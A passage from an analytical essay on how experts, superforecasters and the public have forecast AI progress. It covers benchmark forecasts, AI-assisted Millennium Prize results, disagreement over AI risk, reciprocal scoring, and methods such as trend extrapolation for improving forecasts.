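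| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Similar | Two solved, but not officially resolved |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | Statistical parity in July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on hard programming problems. The panel made its forecasts between November 20 and December 20, 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

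The forecast was too low, but the error is less serious than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The institute said that the question would resolve at 33% or higher even if models did worse on later sets, so only the best result counts. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving each problem has a 16% chance of getting at least five right on one set, but a 51% chance of doing so at least once in four sets. A forecaster who considered only how good the models were would have guessed too low.

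FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems written by experts, and the panel's question covered only its first three tiers of difficulty. The median expert expected the best AI score to rise from 19% in April 2025 to 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public expected 27%, 38% and 50% by the same dates.

The best score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median expert's central forecast was lower, but the median expert also gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, so the result was just inside the experts' range. The median member of the public gave the same chance to a score above 35%, so the result was outside the public's range.

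Their longer-term forecasts look much worse. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, which is harder than the three tiers in the question, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). This doesn't prove that AI systems have passed 75% on Tiers 1 to 3, but they almost certainly have, four years before the median expert expected.

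**Software tasks.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long the work would take a human expert. In the survey of April and May 2026, experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

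The experts' forecasts for different dates also fit together poorly. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have extended the trend for a few months and then defaulted to caution.

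### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel's most surprising forecasts were about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

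The panel answered in August and September 2025. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a computer had checked the result in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

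Many of the low forecasters had argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution by anybody is

1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.3) = 9% by the end of 2027

1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3) = 19% by the end of 2030

These are almost the same as the median expert's forecasts. The experts gave AI about the same chance over the next five years as the historical record implies for human mathematicians, though they may have arrived at their numbers in other ways.

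Forecasters who gave high probabilities had paid more attention to recent events. They often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a different company solved it about two months after the year and a half had passed. One expert arguing for a low probability cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

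The low forecasts for 2027 could still prove right because of the question's wording. It resolves to Yes only after credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial AI assistance. The institute's president called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", but the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an award requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute cannot award the prize before late 2028.

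The question doesn't require an award, so a clear statement from the institute might be enough. If people rather than an AI system claim the solution, a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was important and that the solution probably could not have been produced without it. This requirement could complicate the Riemann case, because mathematicians are checking a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. It is less of a problem for Navier–Stokes, where AI agents found the solution.

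A 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81 on the short Brier scale if the answer is Yes and 0.01 if it is No. Some forecasters who gave low probabilities mentioned the two-year wait, and they would deserve credit for reading the rules. But a good score that came from allowing for the wait would not be evidence that they had foreseen what AI could do.

### Did anyone forecast AI well?

The panel's ForecastBench question is harder to judge. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median dates for AI beating the benchmark's superforecaster score as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with that score. The question requires AI to beat it, so the forecasts may not have failed yet, but the superforecasters' date now looks the most realistic of the three.

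Some superforecasters chose an early date because they doubted the test. They shared Good Judgment's concerns about the old human baseline and the choice of questions, and expected one of the many AI entries to succeed eventually by chance. They could be right about the date, then, without having expected AI to become better at geopolitical judgement.

Forecasters in a survey about AI in 2025 did better than the panel. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right, and Epoch AI also judged their forecast accurate on a test of AI research tasks. Their median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they forecast 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close when it thought the best score was 66.3%, but later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubles the error. The AI Futures Project's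 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

This survey may have done better on FrontierMath because it started from a higher baseline, which was 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. LEAP told its panellists that the best score was 19%. Either way, forecasters do not always greatly underestimate AI progress, at least on benchmarks less than a year ahead.

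Even so, Hypermind's forecasters in 2021, the tournament's participants in 2022 and the LEAP panellists in 2025 all missed in the same direction. The same mistake by three groups in different years is better evidence of a lasting bias than four related questions in one tournament. The bias may be shrinking, since forecasters have been revising their views upwards. LEAP asks panellists to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them.

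### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose views about long-term risks to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had been unusually worried about human extinction, for example, policymakers would have had a reason to worry more. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

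This result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the correlation between people's scores on two similar sets of questions. If skill had a true correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about risk, and the scores had a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would be

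0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13

With all 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have failed to detect this one. The participants were also similar in accuracy, and most of the questions were not about AI.

The people who expected Olympiad gold were better at forecasting how quickly AI would improve, but they may not be better at forecasting whether advanced AI would kill people. That depends on other things, such as how well its developers can control it and how governments respond.

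Karger et al. report large disagreements and "minimal convergence" between experts and superforecasters after discussion, with the widest gap on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, which was to use teams and cash prizes to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until they agreed on good estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. With so few participants, chosen because they disagreed, the study can't show how most experts or superforecasters would respond to a debate. But the result makes it less likely that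 the tournament failed to produce agreement merely because people had too little time to talk.

The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. On the logarithmic score, the experts will outscore the superforecasters by 2.2 if it happens and trail them by less than 0.1 if it doesn't.

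### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, or to learn from her mistakes. The tournament's organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

1. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
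2. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast.
3. Members of the other group do the same in return.
4. The organisers score each prediction by its distance from the other group's median.

If everyone expects the other group to think hard and weigh the evidence well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one. Methods like this are almost as good at identifying skilled forecasters as scoring them against real outcomes, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list them among the ways to find good forecasters when questions won't resolve for years.

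The method's weakness is that it rewards forecasters for repeating a shared mistake. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a risk at 20% but correctly expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared difference, it is 0.036 if she gives her own view and zero if she answers 1%. In 2022, a forecaster who was sure that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 would have scored best against the superforecasters by answering 2.3%, their median.

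Researchers can test agreement with the crowd as a sign of skill only on questions that have resolved, and crowds are usually fairly accurate on those. Forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been too low, so AI may be one of the subjects where this sign is least reliable.

LEAP used a similar idea for one of its most quoted questions. The survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI competes with or surpasses the best human minds and workers. Panellists predicted what *percentage of the panel* would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

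Those are different quantities, as two invented experts show:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 50% |
| Share she expects to choose "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 5% |
| Her expected share | 23% | 23% |

Expert A's calculation is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.23, and Expert B's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. They give the same answer even though Expert B thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Expert A does. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability, so nobody can recover the experts' real beliefs from the average.

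After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and the institute had used it to contrast the experts with the heads of AI companies.

A later LEAP question avoids part of the problem by asking for the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. This is an actual probability, but it still depends on how panellists expect their colleagues to interpret the evidence.

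### Ways to improve forecasts of AI

Organisations that need forecasts of AI could train machine-learning experts to forecast. The evidence that this would help comes mainly from other subjects. Training helped the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, and experts with forecasting experience did best in the disease tournament. For AI, a lesson on base rates would need to cover how to choose one, because the history of the Millennium Prizes and the history of AI benchmarks lead to very different forecasts.

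Another option is a panel that mixes experts with superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate in 2022, so combining them would lose little accuracy, and taking the median of many forecasts was the most effective improvement in that tournament. But mixing the groups would not have prevented the main errors. Averaging their forecasts gives about 5% for the Olympiad question and $4.00 for hydrogen, which actually cost $7.50. Both groups forecast too low each time, so their errors could not cancel out.

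The tournament gives more support to starting with a trend and adjusting it. The trend rule beat individual forecasters, and the crowd's median did not clearly beat the rule. FrontierMath shows how this could work. The best score on the first three tiers rose from about 1% for a model released in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month. A straight line through those points gives

19 + 8.5 × 1.8 = 34% at the end of 2025

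19 + 32.5 × 1.8 = 77% at the end of 2027

The median expert expected 31% and 55%. The line was also too low for 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, but it was closer. (This is only one example, and someone who picked other starting points would have drawn a different line.)

Forecasting from a trend still requires human judgement. A straight line eventually predicts scores above 100%, so somebody has to decide where progress will level off. A single event, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has no useful trend to extend. A forecaster may also have information the trend doesn't reflect, such as that a company has stopped working on a problem or that a model has seen the test questions in training. Judgement may help too when a trend can turn suddenly, as with covid cases in Germany and Poland.

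An organisation could ask its forecasters to write down the trend forecast first, then their own forecast and the reason for any difference. After scoring both for a year or two, it would know whether their adjustments had made the forecasts more or less accurate.
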